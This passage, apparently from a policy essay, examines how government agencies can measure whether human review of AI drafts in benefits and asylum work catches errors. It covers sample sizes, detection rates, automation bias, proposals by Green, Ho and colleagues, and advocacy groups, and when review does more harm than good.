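Here p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error. For a rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 cases. If specialists find errors in about 23 of them, the agency could conclude that the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. If the rate turns out to be 15%, the same sample gives a margin of about 3.3 points.

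The sample size needed hardly depends on how many cases a large agency handles, so checking 456 of 100,000 cases is about as informative as checking 456 of 10,000. A small office benefits less, because with 600 cases in total it would still need to check about 260.

At about 52 minutes per transcript, 456 asylum cases would take one specialist roughly 400 hours, or nearly a quarter of a working year. At the same rate, 10,000 cases would take about five working years.

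Agencies can measure how many real errors officials correct by keeping both the model's draft and the official's final version of each sampled text. The final versions alone show only the errors that remain. If 23 drafts contained a material error and officials had corrected nine, the detection rate would be 39%. The interval would be wide, from 22% to 59%, but the estimate would not depend on how well someone had invented errors for a test.

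Specialists miss errors too. An agency can estimate how many by having two specialists read the same cases separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 12 are the same, then the second specialist caught 60% of the errors the first one found. If she caught the same share of all the errors, there were about 30 in total, and the two specialists together found 26. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to miss the hardest ones.

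The IRS now records calls and reviews a random sample. Ho and colleagues report 2023 accuracy rates of 91.4% for its answers on tax law and 89.2% for its answers about taxpayers' accounts. They found no public accuracy figures for the staff or chatbots that answer questions about SNAP or unemployment benefits.

### Who should have to prove that review works?

Before an agency adopts a tool, Green wants it to publish a written case that the decision suits an algorithm and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool as proposed. Researchers would test the arrangement first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the practitioners who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires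 city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

This would put the burden on the people who choose the tool. None of the 41 policies in Green's survey required a test of people and the algorithm together before adoption. Under his proposal, an agency that skipped this test could not fairly blame a caseworker for failing at the task, because nobody had shown that she could do it.

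However, testing on the public first may be misleading. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four without automation bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and three studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. A test on the public might therefore make review look worse than it would be in an office, while a test on practitioners with no backlog might make it look better. The supplier may also replace the model a few months after the test, so Green's plans for monitoring after adoption matter as much as the test.

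Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their September 2025 report for two American advocacy organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They want claimants, caseworkers and developers to take part in oversight from the first discussion of a tool to its retirement, and claimants to be paid for their time. They also want someone with authority to fix recurring errors in the system, so that caseworkers do not have to correct the same error in every file. If the override rate suddenly falls, managers should find out why. A fall might mean the model has improved or staff have stopped reading, and planting errors could help managers tell which.

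Their list is sensible but mostly untested, and they acknowledge that existing research does not establish which techniques work in benefits offices.

Ho and colleagues argue that American constitutional law already supports continuous evaluation. The government owes people due process, or fair procedures, before it takes away their benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), and the risk of a wrongful decision along with the value of further safeguards. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say how large the risk of a wrongful decision is. Ho and colleagues admit that no existing law explicitly requires the kind of evaluation they propose.

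They would compare each tool with the staff it assists or replaces, since human decisions may be no better. They report that states handled the case wrongly or failed to give adequate notice in nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023. They would also measure how staff use the tool. In 1989 the IRS tried software that guided helpline staff through the questions to ask a caller, and early results suggested that accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. But auditors found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS did more testing.

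### The objection that evaluation needs staff too

All three proposals need people whom agencies lack. The specialists who can judge a difficult asylum summary are often the ones who could be deciding difficult claims. An evaluation duty that applies only to AI could also lead an overwhelmed office to keep a worse manual system. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe a case in Missouri, involving no AI, where the SNAP agency had so few staff that people lost benefits because they could not get an interview.

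They propose matching the evaluation to the stakes. Software that reads scanned documents may need only spot checks, while a system that decides claims needs field trials and continuous monitoring. Small pilots with a fallback would be exempt from the strictest requirements, and an agency with no record of its staff's accuracy could start measuring it when it introduces the tool. They also want dedicated funding, because Congress has previously required evaluations without funding them.

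The objection is stronger against Green's full procedure than against sampling. A national asylum system can spare a few hundred hours a year, but a council with a dozen social workers would struggle to. Councils that use the same version of a transcription tool, with the same settings, could share a sample.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban reply that agencies should count oversight as part of a tool's cost and expect it to offset some of the hoped-for savings. If the tool doesn't save money after the agency pays for checking, the original business case was wrong.

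### Dropping review where it adds nothing

An agency could also find the hours by ending checks that do not work. Reviewers sometimes make a sound output worse, so review reduces errors only if they correct more than they introduce. Let e be the share of outputs with a material error, D the detection rate, and B the share of sound outputs that officials spoil. If officials correct every error they detect, review helps when:

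e × D > (1 − e) × B

If 5% of outputs contain errors and officials catch 40% of those, they remove two errors per 100 outputs. Review then does more harm than good if they introduce errors into more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. If a better model makes errors in only 1% of outputs, the limit falls to about 0.4% at the same detection rate. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who had to judge answers from memory, were well above the limit when they used accurate chatbots.

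Green criticizes government algorithms but accepts that a reliable one should mostly decide alone when a decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. An agency might reasonably stop checking every appointment letter, use the time to check a random sample each month, and give recipients a telephone number for reporting mistakes. Recipients can usually spot a mistake in these letters, and staff can easily correct it.

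Sampling and appeals protect people much less when the error is hidden or the harm is hard to reverse. Sampling can show that a tool needs fixing, but the fix mainly helps later claimants. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that people who appeal often have no lawyer and cannot understand the system they are challenging, and that hearing officers often defer to it. Ho and colleagues add that individual appeals probably do little to improve a system's overall accuracy.

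If a summary leaves out an asylum claimant's visit to the police and she never sees the summary, she cannot appeal against the omission. The official therefore still has to read the transcript. If the summary then saves the official no time, the agency could stop producing it.
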